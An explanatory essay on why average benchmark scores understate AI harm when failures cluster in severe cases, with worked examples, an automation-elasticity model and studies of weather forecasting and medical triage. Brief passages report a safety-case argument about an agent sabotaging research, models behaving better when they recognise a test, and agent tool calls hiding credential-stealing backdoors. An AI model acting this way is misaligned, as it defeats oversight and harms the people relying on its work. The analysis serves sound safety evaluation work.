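# Evaluating AI systems when failures are likeliest where they do the most harm

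## What an average score leaves out

Developers and researchers measure AI systems mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method, so that anyone can compare systems. The result is usually a single average, the share of tasks the system got right. This average is often a good enough summary of ability, but it is a poor guide to harm when some mistakes do much more damage than others and the system makes more of its mistakes where the damage is greatest. Researchers have measured this combination in weather forecasting, medical triage and driving.

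Most AI safety benchmarks measure how often a system fails but not how severe each failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them, or 79%, relied mainly or wholly on the share of tests passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and just 14 of those came with a principled reason for the levels chosen. Tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools, have the same limitation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mean success rate counts a harmless formatting error and the deletion of someone's files as one failure each.

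The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists predicting worst-case risks among the persistent difficulties of current testing. Severity accounts for only part of the evaluation gap, since test tasks can also differ from real ones in other ways, but simple arithmetic can make that part exact.

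### Failure, severity and the mix of cases

A system fails when it does not do what it should, and its failure rate is the share of cases in which it fails. Someone has to write down what the system should do before anyone can count failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and treats it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning lacks support and passes the question to a person. An ordinary accuracy score would count the first case as a success and the second as a failure.

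A failure rate also depends on which cases go into it. The deployment distribution is how often each kind of case occurs in real use, and a benchmark may have a different mix. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The model refused 97.8% of test requests for self-harm content and 95.1% of those for hateful or toxic content, so it failed a little over twice as often on the hateful ones. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real chatbot conversations, at 0.14% against 0.05%. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests were gives an estimated exposure about six times higher for hateful content, even though the refusal rates differ by only 2.7 percentage points.

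Severity is how much harm follows if the system fails in a given case. It depends more on the case than on the system, since a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong film recommendation, whichever system makes the mistake. Failure and harm are separate events. A human reviewer or a permission limit may stop a failure before it does harm. Srivastava (2026) also insists, in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, that a system can do harm while working exactly as intended. We assume for now that there are no such safeguards and that every failure does its full damage.

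Averaging severities requires a scale on which 1,000 is a thousand times as bad as 1, such as money, hours of outage or number of people affected. Labels like "high" or "level 4" don't form such a scale, and Srivastava leaves harms that have only these labels out of the calculation.

Formal definitions of risk include both the probability and the severity of harm. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines risk as the combination of the two (European Commission, *Article 3*), but the definition doesn't specify how to combine them. One method is to multiply probability by severity in each case and then average the products, which gives expected harm, the average harm per use. Another is to multiply the average probability by the average severity. The second method is easier because a benchmark already supplies the average failure rate, but the results can differ by a factor of ten or more.

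### The covariance term

The system fails in case x with probability p(x), and a failure in that case causes average harm s(x). Expected harm is E[p·s], where E[ ] is an average over the deployment distribution, with each case weighted by how often it occurs.

To compare this with the product of the averages, split each quantity into its average and its deviation from that average: p = E[p] + (p − E[p]), and s = E[s] + (s − E[s]). Multiplying these out gives four terms. Two of them consist of a constant times a single deviation, and they average to zero, because the cases above the average cancel those below it. What remains is

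E[p·s] = E[p]·E[s] + Cov(p, s)

where Cov(p, s), the covariance, is the average of (p − E[p])·(s − E[s]).

Expected harm is the average failure rate times the average severity, plus the failure-severity covariance, which corrects for where the failures fall. A case raises the covariance when its chance of failure and its severity are both above average or both below, and lowers it when one is above and the other below.

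The covariance is positive if the system tends to fail where failure does the most harm, and an estimate of harm from the two averages is then too low. It is negative if the system is most reliable in the most severe cases, perhaps because its developers put most of their work into them. It is zero if the chance of failure neither rises nor falls with severity overall, as when every case is equally severe or the system is equally likely to fail in every case. If it is zero for two systems that do the same work, the one with the lower failure rate also does less harm, so the benchmark average ranks them correctly.

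The covariance between failure probability p and severity s equals their correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of each. Because severities can range over several orders of magnitude, even a weak tendency to fail more often on severe cases can add more to expected harm than the product of average p and average s does.

### Two systems compared

Suppose 99% of uses are routine, where a failure has a severity of 1, and 1% are critical, where a failure has a severity of 1,000. System A fails in 1% of routine cases and 20% of critical ones. System B fails in 3% of routine cases and 2% of critical ones. These numbers are invented, and the severity ratio is large to make the effect clear.

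| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in routine cases | 1% | 3% |
| Failure rate in critical cases | 20% | 2% |
| Overall failure rate | 1.19% | 2.99% |
| Average failure rate × average severity | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Failure-severity covariance | +1.88 | −0.10 |
| Expected harm per use | 2.01 | 0.23 |

System B fails two and a half times as often as system A, but A's expected harm is almost nine times B's. Expected harm is the share of cases times the failure rate times the harm per failure, added up over routine and critical cases. For A, routine cases contribute 0.99 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.01, and critical cases contribute 0.01 × 0.20 × 1,000, or 2. Critical cases therefore account for about one in six of A's failures but more than 99% of its expected harm.

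The average severity is 10.99 for both systems, since both face the same cases. Multiplying that by A's failure rate of 1.19% gives 0.13, about a fifteenth of the true figure. The same calculation for B gives 0.33, which is too high because B's covariance is negative. A benchmark would put the two systems in the wrong order even if its mix of cases matched real use perfectly.

The reversal doesn't depend on the figure of 1,000 either. A and B do equal harm when a critical failure is 11 times as bad as a routine one, and B is safer at any higher ratio. With only two kinds of case, the correlation between p and s is perfect, which real data would never show. But even a correlation of 0.1, with the same spreads as in system A, would give a covariance of 0.19, more than the 0.13 that comes from the averages.

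Srivastava instead writes expected loss as the chance of failure, times the chance that a failure leads to harm, times the average severity when both happen. This formula is exact without a covariance term because its last factor is an average over harmful failures only. That factor is 169 for A and less than 8 for B. Replacing it with the average severity of all cases, 10.99, reintroduces the error.

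Evaluators can avoid the error by dividing the cases into strata, which are groups of similar severity or difficulty that they test and report separately. If all the cases in a stratum are equally severe, the covariance inside it is zero, so failure rate times severity gives the stratum's expected harm. Weighting each stratum's result by its share of real use and adding up gives the overall expected harm, as in the sum for A above. The strata have to follow severity closely, though. A stratum labelled "medical" that held questions about both vitamins and overdoses would have a covariance of its own, and its average could mislead just as the overall average can.

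### Across cases and over time

The covariance discussed so far describes a system at one moment, across all the cases it handles. Failures can also become both more likely and more harmful over time, as people give a system harder and higher-stakes work, even if the covariance at each moment is zero.

Suppose an assistant handles only tasks of severity 1 in its first year and has a 1% chance of failing each one. In its second year, users give it only tasks of severity 100, and it has a 5% chance of failing each one. Within either year, multiplying the average failure rate by the average severity gives the correct expected harm per use. From the first year to the second, the failure rate grows fivefold, but expected harm grows 500-fold, from 0.01 to 5 per use. When equal numbers of tasks from the two years are pooled, the covariance between failure and severity is about 1, although it is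 zero within each year.

The covariance over a whole period is the average of the covariances within its parts, plus the covariance between the parts' averages. An evaluation at launch can estimate the covariance within the first part, but evaluators need evidence about future use to predict how the averages will change afterwards.

System A would show both patterns together if critical cases grew from 1% to 5% of its work, even if the system itself didn't change. Its failure rate would rise from 1.19% to 1.95%, which might not alarm anyone, while its expected harm would rise from 2 to 10 per use.

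### When average performance is enough

How much this matters depends on how much harm a handful of decisions can do. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) called a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only about a system's average behaviour over long periods, meaning much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. Developers then do not have to foresee every difficult case. When the inputs change, the system may do badly until retraining on the new cases corrects it, but it does little harm in the meantime because each decision matters little.

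The formal version compares the system's total utility with what an aligned system, meaning one that acts as its developers intend, would achieve. The goal is to keep the shortfall within the order of ρk√T, where ρ is the largest difference any single decision can make to overall utility, k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from one, and T is the total number of decisions. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the limit on the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system is used more. The guarantee is useful only if ρk, the damage the system could do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. Mathematicians can prove such limits for convex loss functions, which exclude those used to train neural networks. Christiano gives informal reasons to expect a similar limit for neural networks.

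This argument concerns average utility, in which a severe error already counts for more than a minor one, so it doesn't justify averaging right and wrong answers in general. A plain failure rate guarantees only that expected harm is no higher than the failure rate times the worst severity. In the example, that ceiling is 11.9 for A and 29.9 for B. Both ceilings are correct but loose, and A has the lower ceiling despite its higher expected harm. The ceiling becomes useful when the worst severity is low.

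*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a company could safely let an AI agent do research on its behalf. Training would keep the share of bad outputs below a small bound. Since nobody could tell where the remaining errors would fall, Buhl and colleagues assume that each one does as much harm as it can, and they try to keep that harm tolerable. The agent would work in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and the developers would reset it after each run. For the argument to hold, sabotaging the research must take more bad actions than the error bound allows in one run.

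That last step may not stay true. Buhl and colleagues note that a low-stakes setting might not remain so if an agent keeps learning in use, because it could gain access to more harmful actions and so need fewer of them to do serious harm. They also suggest that human judging errors might be anticorrelated with severity (a negative covariance, in the terms used above), so that whatever slips through is inconsequential. They call this plausible but offer no measurement, and the system's safety could depend on it.

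Low stakes do not guarantee safety. Christiano describes a world in which every big change requires thousands of small steps, and things still go badly wrong because people cannot understand what the AI is doing at each step. Stakes are also often high. Christiano split alignment roughly into low stakes and "handling catastrophes", and was not quite sure how to formulate the second part. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument does not hold in high-stakes settings, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be in such settings.

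In a high-stakes setting, a single failure can matter by itself. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as an engineering assistant suggesting a project that leads to large-scale harm. According to the paper, training for good average performance can leave the probability of such an event largely uncontrolled. Even expected harm is an inadequate measure here, since an average can be small while a severe outcome remains possible. System A has a critical failure about once in 500 uses and system B about once in 5,000. If even one such failure is unacceptable, B is also unfit for the work, and an evaluator needs to measure the worst outcomes directly, for example with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss among them.

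## Why failures become likelier and more harmful at the same time

In the calculations so far, every failure did its full damage. If safeguards can stop some failures, expected harm also depends on how many get through, and more do when a system acts with less supervision. Systems also tend to have less supervision on harder tasks and on tasks where mistakes do more harm. When these conditions coincide, failures are more likely, more harmful and more likely to get past safeguards.

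### A chain of three factors

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss per decision, their name for expected harm, as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, a) × E[S | H]

Here F is a failure, H is harm, S is its severity, and a is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The three factors are the failure rate, the share of failures that lead to harm, and the average severity of that harm.

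Only the second factor depends on automation. Srivastava and Sah assume that the failure rate stays the same however much an organisation automates, which they consider plausible when one team builds and validates the model and another later decides how to deploy it. They also treat severity as fixed. If every bad output that the system acts on does harm, the second factor is the chance that the system acts on a bad output. Engineers can measure and reduce that chance, for example by detecting errors sooner or making the system easier to stop.

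To express how strongly automation affects expected loss, Srivastava and Sah use an elasticity:

ε = d log E[Loss] / d log a

This is roughly the percentage by which expected loss rises when automation rises by 1%. Under their assumptions it equals the elasticity of the second factor alone. They leave its measurement to future work, but one of their invented examples implies a value. A lender's system fails on 3% of loan applications, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. At an automation level of 0.9, 85% of failures get through, so the expected loss per application is $1,275. At 0.1, human reviewers catch all but 15% of failures, and the expected loss is $225. A ninefold rise in automation therefore multiplies the loss by 5.7, which corresponds to a constant elasticity of about 0.8.

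### When all three factors depend on automation

Srivastava and Sah themselves give reasons to doubt that the other two factors stay fixed. Their main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed new software on 1 August 2012. An error in the installation reactivated old code, and the system lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff stopped it. Heavy automation let the failure through, but Srivastava and Sah suggest that it may also have discouraged thorough testing, which would have made the failure more likely. They add that an AI agent's errors can compound over several actions before anyone notices, which raises severity. They say it is an open question whether organisations also choose more automated systems for higher-stakes work.

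The case illustrates these mechanisms but gives little basis for measuring them. Srivastava and Sah calculate a 98% chance of failure for Knight's software release, but they work backwards from the loss that occurred, and nobody can tell from a single event how likely it was.

In R-BED, Srivastava later made all three factors depend on the whole configured system, meaning the model together with its tools, permissions and safeguards. A configuration isn't a number, so it has no elasticity. If we keep automation as a number but let every factor depend on it, the chain becomes

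E[Loss | a] = P(F | a) × P(H | F, a) × E[S | H, F, a]

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so differentiating with respect to log a gives

ε = ε_F + ε_H + ε_S

where the three terms are the elasticities of the failure rate, of the share of failures that do harm, and of severity. The elasticities add, which means that the effects on expected harm multiply.

Suppose the three elasticities are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and automation doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

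| Factor | Elasticity | Effect of doubling automation |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.5 | × 1.4 |
| Share of failures that do harm | 0.8 | × 1.7 |
| Average severity of the harm | 1.0 | × 2.0 |
| Expected harm | 2.3 | × 4.9 |

An evaluator who lets only the second factor change would predict that expected harm rises 1.7-fold, about a third of the true increase. Averaging each factor separately across uses also underestimates harm. If half of all uses are at the lower level of automation and half at the higher, average expected harm is 2.96 times its value at the lower level. Multiplying the separate averages gives only 2.48 times, because this method ignores the fact that all three factors are high in the same uses.

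The size of an elasticity depends on the numbers assigned to the levels of automation. Squaring those numbers would halve all three elasticities. Srivastava and Sah rate a deployment on who makes the decision, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect failures, and they take the highest of the three ratings. Under this rule, a system that needs human approval should score at least 0.5, yet they give the lender's system with human review 0.1. The figure of 4.9 therefore shows only how quickly moderate effects compound. Elasticities can also be negative. The failure rate's elasticity would be negative if organisations tested their most automated systems most carefully.

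### Defaults and losses in credit risk

Lenders face a similar problem and have decades of data on it. A lender's expected loss per dollar lent is the chance that the borrower defaults times the share of the money lost in a default. *The Link between Default and Recovery Rates* (Altman, Brady and colleagues, 2005) found that the two rise together for US corporate bonds, although many credit models had treated them as independent.

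According to the 2003 working-paper version of Altman and colleagues' study, 1.25% of high-yield bonds by value defaulted in 1997, and investors could sell the defaulted bonds for 54.2 cents on the dollar. In 2001, 9.8% defaulted and the price was 25.5 cents. The default rate rose almost eightfold, but the total loss, including missed interest, rose about twelvefold, from 0.65% to 7.76% of the market. When Altman and colleagues simulated a portfolio of bank loans, treating defaults and recoveries as uncorrelated understated both expected and extreme losses by about 30%.

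A recession pushes more firms into default and lowers the value of what they own, so creditors recover less from each default. But the default rate predicted recoveries better than economic growth did. Altman and colleagues attribute this to supply and demand. Only a small group of specialist investors buys defaulted bonds, so a larger number of defaults lowers the price of each bond and directly increases the loss from each default.

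Bank regulators responded by asking for loss estimates that reflect economic downturns. The Basel Committee's *Background note on LGD quantification* (2004) explains that its capital formula already converted each borrower's average chance of default into the chance in a very severe downturn, but did not adjust the loss in a default in the same way. Banks that use their own loss estimates must therefore make that adjustment themselves. The current rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements, still require this where necessary, but accept that losses on some kinds of loan may not vary much with the economy.

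A bad year does not always raise the loss on each default, so a lender has to know what kind of bad year it is preparing for. Global Credit Data's *Recovery Rate Report 2026* (2026) covers 187,969 defaulted corporate credit facilities. Banks recovered 68% on defaults from the 2008–2009 financial crisis, compared with 77% in other years, but they recovered 79% on defaults from 2020, the first year of Covid.

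### Common causes in AI systems

AI has no single counterpart to a recession, but several things can raise more than one factor of the chain at once.

The simplest reason is that dangerous conditions are rare in training data. People design buildings, roads and medical routines for ordinary conditions, which is partly why extreme ones do more damage. A model has few examples of those extreme conditions to learn from, and training for good average performance may not make up for that. Failure rate and severity then rise in the same cases, even if the level of automation never changes. But the covariance between failure rate and severity is positive only if the rare cases are, on the whole, also the more dangerous ones. A misspelt film title, for example, may be rare and confusing to a model, but it's harmless.

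Automation can add to this problem. Srivastava and Sah point out that automated systems may handle more decisions and so encounter more unusual cases, including some that a person might have chosen to handle themselves.

People also oversee less of an agent's work as tasks become more complex. Someone can check a one-line change to a program at a glance, but can't realistically approve each of several hundred steps. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how a more autonomous agent can keep building on an error that no one has noticed, and may return control only after it has taken the important actions. It adds that the effects are wider and harder to undo. More failures then go uncaught, and each does more harm. Complex tasks are also usually harder for the agent, so it fails more often.

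Including a person in the process doesn't guarantee that they will check the agent's work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends partly on their trust in it, how much time they have and how tired they are. R-BED therefore gives no credit for human involvement alone. Srivastava proposes that evaluators plant errors, give reviewers a realistic workload and measure how many of the errors they catch. A reviewer who can't block or reverse an action doesn't count as a safeguard.

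People also give more authority to systems that have worked well, which is reasonable if the new work resembles the old. But most of a system's record comes from routine cases, so a good record is weak evidence of how it handles critical ones. In the earlier example, 1% of cases were critical and system A failed in a fifth of them. Someone who had given it 50 tasks would have a 60% chance of having seen no critical cases, and would probably think the system very reliable. If they then let it make payments or delete files without asking, more failures would get through and each could do more damage. Test results can create the same misplaced trust, particularly if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

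Finally, people in the worst situations may use a system differently from everyone else. Someone in a medical emergency may leave out important facts, and someone in a mental health crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours. Both may be less able to spot a bad answer or ask anyone else. The system receives inputs its developers tested less, from people a mistake would hurt more. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that evaluating harm means examining the vulnerability of the people affected as well as the model's behaviour. The argument is plausible, but its evidence is mostly counts of reported incidents, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Such counts can't show whether vulnerable people encounter more failures or are only hurt more by each one.

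### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data here on oversight and trust. It draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's Claude models, and on complete sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message.

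For the first source, Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk (how much harm could follow if the action went wrong) and for autonomy (how independently the agent was acting). Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

Humans were less involved in harder tasks. They had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

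The Claude Code data fit the second explanation. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to more than 40%. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't fully explain it.

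However, experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in. That may work well for software, where people can test the result before using it. But Anthropic didn't measure whether it catches as many failures as prior approval, and stepping in after an irreversible action is too late.

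Most actions were low-risk, and only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Software engineering made up nearly half of all calls.

These figures have several limits:

- **Scoring by the model.** Claude assigned the scores, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic from checking the underlying data by hand. In validation tests Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% are upper bounds.
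- **Single calls.** The study could not link calls from other companies' agents into whole tasks. If each action in a 100-step task had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of such tasks would include at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true share may be very different, but the figure for single calls can't settle it.
- **One provider and period.** The data cover only Anthropic's models, in late 2025 and early 2026. Some customers may also have had people review the results later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

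More importantly, the study did not measure how often the sampled calls failed. Its risk score is closer to severity than to expected harm, so the study can't be used to estimate how failure rates vary with severity. Complexity is also not the same as severity, since a compiler is hard to write but an error in it may do little damage. The study supports the claim that complex tasks get less oversight, but it does not show that errors in those tasks do the most harm.

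### Forces in the other direction

Some of the same findings suggest that people and products avoid combining high risk with high autonomy. When Anthropic plotted its groups of calls by risk and autonomy, few scored high on both. Agents that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, and those that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. One group that scored high on both, at 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, consisted of attempts to hide backdoors for stealing access keys, though Anthropic believes many such calls were security tests. These scores are averages, so a group with moderate scores may still contain a few calls that are both risky and autonomous. Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, and unusual uses would fall into those groups.

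One reason for the pattern is that people keep AI away from critical work, or supervise it more closely there. This makes economic sense in Srivastava and Sah's model, where the level of automation that minimises total cost falls as severity rises, because each failure that gets through costs more. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also adjusted their monitoring to how risky a task felt.

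Many products build in the same caution. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, Claude Code can only read files by default and needs approval to edit them or run commands. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform with finer-grained rules. Its agents can freely read logs and edit files in the user's project, but must ask before they submit a job or write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter the agent's own permissions. If such rules work, a smaller share of severe failures gets through, which offsets some of the other effects.

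Models can also limit their own autonomy. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and these stops rose more steeply with complexity than human interruptions did. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Autonomy can also increase without more failures. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

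These protections work best when someone can recognise the danger in advance. A permission rule can stop a purchase or a deletion because the type of action is easy to identify, but it can't easily stop a wrong drug dose in an otherwise ordinary answer. How people use agents may also change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that greater capability doesn't inevitably bring greater autonomy, so developers can choose whether to limit autonomy. Anthropic expects more work that is both risky and autonomous as agents spread beyond software, although it notes that trust may grow more slowly in medicine, law and finance, where results are harder to check.

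The balance between the causes and the counter-forces will differ from one use to another, and incident records aren't yet enough to determine it. Srivastava and Sah point out that most classifications of AI incidents don't record how automated the system was when it failed. Researchers could add this fairly easily. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) had an AI model classify 9,001 incidents by type of harm, who suffered it and other features, and on a sample of 100 it agreed closely with a human coder. But incident databases record only the uses that went wrong. To estimate how failure rate changes with severity, researchers also need to know how many similar cases the system got right.

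## Measured cases in weather forecasting, medical triage and driving

Researchers in weather forecasting, medical triage and driving have data on successes, which incident databases lack, and can separate ordinary cases from dangerous ones. The results are mixed. Several AI weather models are more accurate on average than a leading physics-based model, but less accurate on record-breaking extremes. Early automatic braking systems prevented many pedestrian crashes, but apparently none on unlit roads at night, where about a third of pedestrian deaths occur. But chatbots in one large test made fewer mistakes on psychiatric emergencies than on less urgent cases, and Waymo's driverless cars outperform human drivers by a wider margin on serious crashes than on injury crashes overall.

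### Record-breaking weather

Traditional forecasting models solve physical equations to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next. They are much faster, and now more accurate on many standard tests. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI models are still more accurate when the weather is more extreme than anything in their training data.

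Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models had learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, mainly using data from 1979 to 2017. For each of about 244,000 land grid cells outside Antarctica, the researchers found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in those years for each calendar month. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

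The main measure was root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). Pangu-Weather did not, but all three beat HRES on wind at nearly all lead times. On the record-breaking events, however, HRES was more accurate than every AI model on heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead or less, and shrank beyond five days.

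Both results can be true because heat records are rare. In the test year, about one in 1,100 combinations of place and time was a heat record. If a model's squared errors were ten times larger on those records than elsewhere, its overall average squared error would rise by less than 1%.

A looser definition of "extreme" would also have hidden the reversal. Evaluators often set the threshold near the 95th percentile of the test data to get a large enough sample, but most events above that threshold are only moderately extreme. GraphCast outperformed physics-based models on such events in earlier work. A stratum called "extreme weather" can therefore mislead in the same way as the "medical" stratum in the first section.

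The AI models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. Most of this error came from forecasting temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, as if the models' predictions were capped near the most extreme value in their training data. HRES's error on cold records was nearly constant whatever the margin, and it had only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind. The AI models forecast fewer records than occurred and tended to miss the same ones, so a second AI model would be a poor check on the first.

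Damage probably also rises with the margin by which an event exceeds the weather of recent decades. Zhang and colleagues point out that losses tend to be particularly large when that margin is wide, which fits the common cause described in the previous section.

But the study measured forecast error, not damage. Because it defines records by calendar month, an unusually mild January day counts as a heat record even if it harms nobody, and a record in an empty part of Siberia counts as much as one in a city. Error grew with the margin, which is good evidence that the covariance between failure and severity is positive here, but researchers would need data on who was exposed and how badly they were harmed to estimate its size.

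Some technical choices could have biased the comparison, and Zhang and colleagues tested most of them:

- **Choosing events by their outcome.** This can reward a model that predicts extremes too often, because its false alarms drop out of the sample. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on events that both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast as records. HRES still did better, although on a much smaller set.
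- **Different reference data.** They scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the European Centre's own analysis, as is usual in the field. HRES also won when they scored it and adapted versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same data.
- **Repeated counting.** One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so the roughly 249,000 events are far from independent. The same pattern appeared in 2018, however, and across seasons and climate zones.
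- **Training years.** The version of GraphCast used for 2020 had also trained on 2018 and 2019, so it may already have seen weather as extreme as some of the "records". That should have made its test easier.

The study excluded rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable in some regions, so it can't say whether the same holds for floods.

The reversal probably occurs because these AI models contain no physical laws. They interpolate between past weather patterns, which works well unless the new pattern lies outside the range of the old ones. A physical equation still applies when the temperature is two degrees above the previous record. The training goal may also contribute, because a model that minimises its average squared error learns to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes, which smooths out sharp peaks.

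It isn't settled whether newer AI models have closed the gap, because the three models in the study date from 2023. Zhang and colleagues did not test newer probabilistic models, which forecast a range of outcomes and should smooth less. They expect these models to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather, because the models learn from the same historical data.

Some evidence suggests that developers can fix the problem. Another AI model, FourCastNet, became much better at forecasting tropical cyclones when its training data included them. GraphCast also predicted the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms in other regions. Physical climate models can generate many plausible extremes for training, an option that few other fields have. Until someone shows that this works for record-breaking weather in general, Zhang and colleagues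 recommend running AI and physics-based models side by side.

### Four medical emergencies

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage is recommending less urgent care than the person needs, and over-triage is recommending more. Under-triaging an emergency is a failure in a critical case, because the patient may die before seeing a doctor.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions. Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes, or short descriptions of a patient's situation, and the researchers produced 16 variants of each. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether there were barriers to getting care, and whether the message included an anchor, a suggestion that might pull the answer towards it. ChatGPT Health had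 to choose between monitoring at home (A), seeing a doctor in the next few weeks (B), seeing one within 24 to 48 hours (C) and going to the emergency department now (D).

It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, a result that received wide press coverage. On the standard version of the 60 vignettes, 80% of its answers were acceptable. It looks like system A in the first section, with a respectable average but a very high failure rate where failure does the most harm.

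The 52% rests on much less evidence than the size of the study suggests. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found in the released data that only four of the 60 vignettes had D as their sole acceptable answer. Two described an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each condition, one vignette included measurements such as vital signs or laboratory results, and the other gave only symptoms. Each of the four vignettes had 16 variants, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the resulting 64 cases.

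Of those 33 responses, 28 were about asthma, so the under-triage rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. If the test had included only one of these conditions, the overall rate would have looked either alarming or fairly mild. If all 64 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 63%. But the responses include 16 versions of the same asthma attack, so they provide a lot of evidence about these four vignettes but little about emergencies in general.

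### How the answer format changed the result

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the standard version of all 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer separately. Under the original prompt, the model had to choose a single letter and give a confidence score, even if it would normally ask a question first. In the alternatives, the researchers either removed those instructions or rewrote the vignette as a patient's message with the same facts.

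| Question | Answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording, instructions removed | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's message | Letter | 84% | 21% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points across the formats, while the under-triage rate for emergencies varied by 33 points. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would conclude that the format hardly mattered.

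The 50% figure overstates how bad the advice was. Two AI judges converted each free-text answer to a letter, and every emergency they marked as under-triaged had received a C. For the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, a typical answer recommended checking glucose and ketones, seeing someone that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or couldn't be taken. The judges were told to score only the main recommendation, so they recorded this as C. Of all the free-text answers, 60% made more urgent care depend on information the model did not yet have. In a real conversation, the patient could reply and the model could change its advice.

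But models don't always do better when they answer with a letter. In a separate experiment with another asthma vignette, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to give a letter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in none. When they could write freely, both recommended it in all 25 runs.

The correct answers are also open to dispute. The symptoms-only vignettes were copies of the others with the measurements removed but the same required answer. A doctor who reviewed a sample of responses disagreed that the asthma cases required D. In the symptoms-only version, the patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. The same doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, though this was one person's view of a small sample that deliberately included difficult cases.

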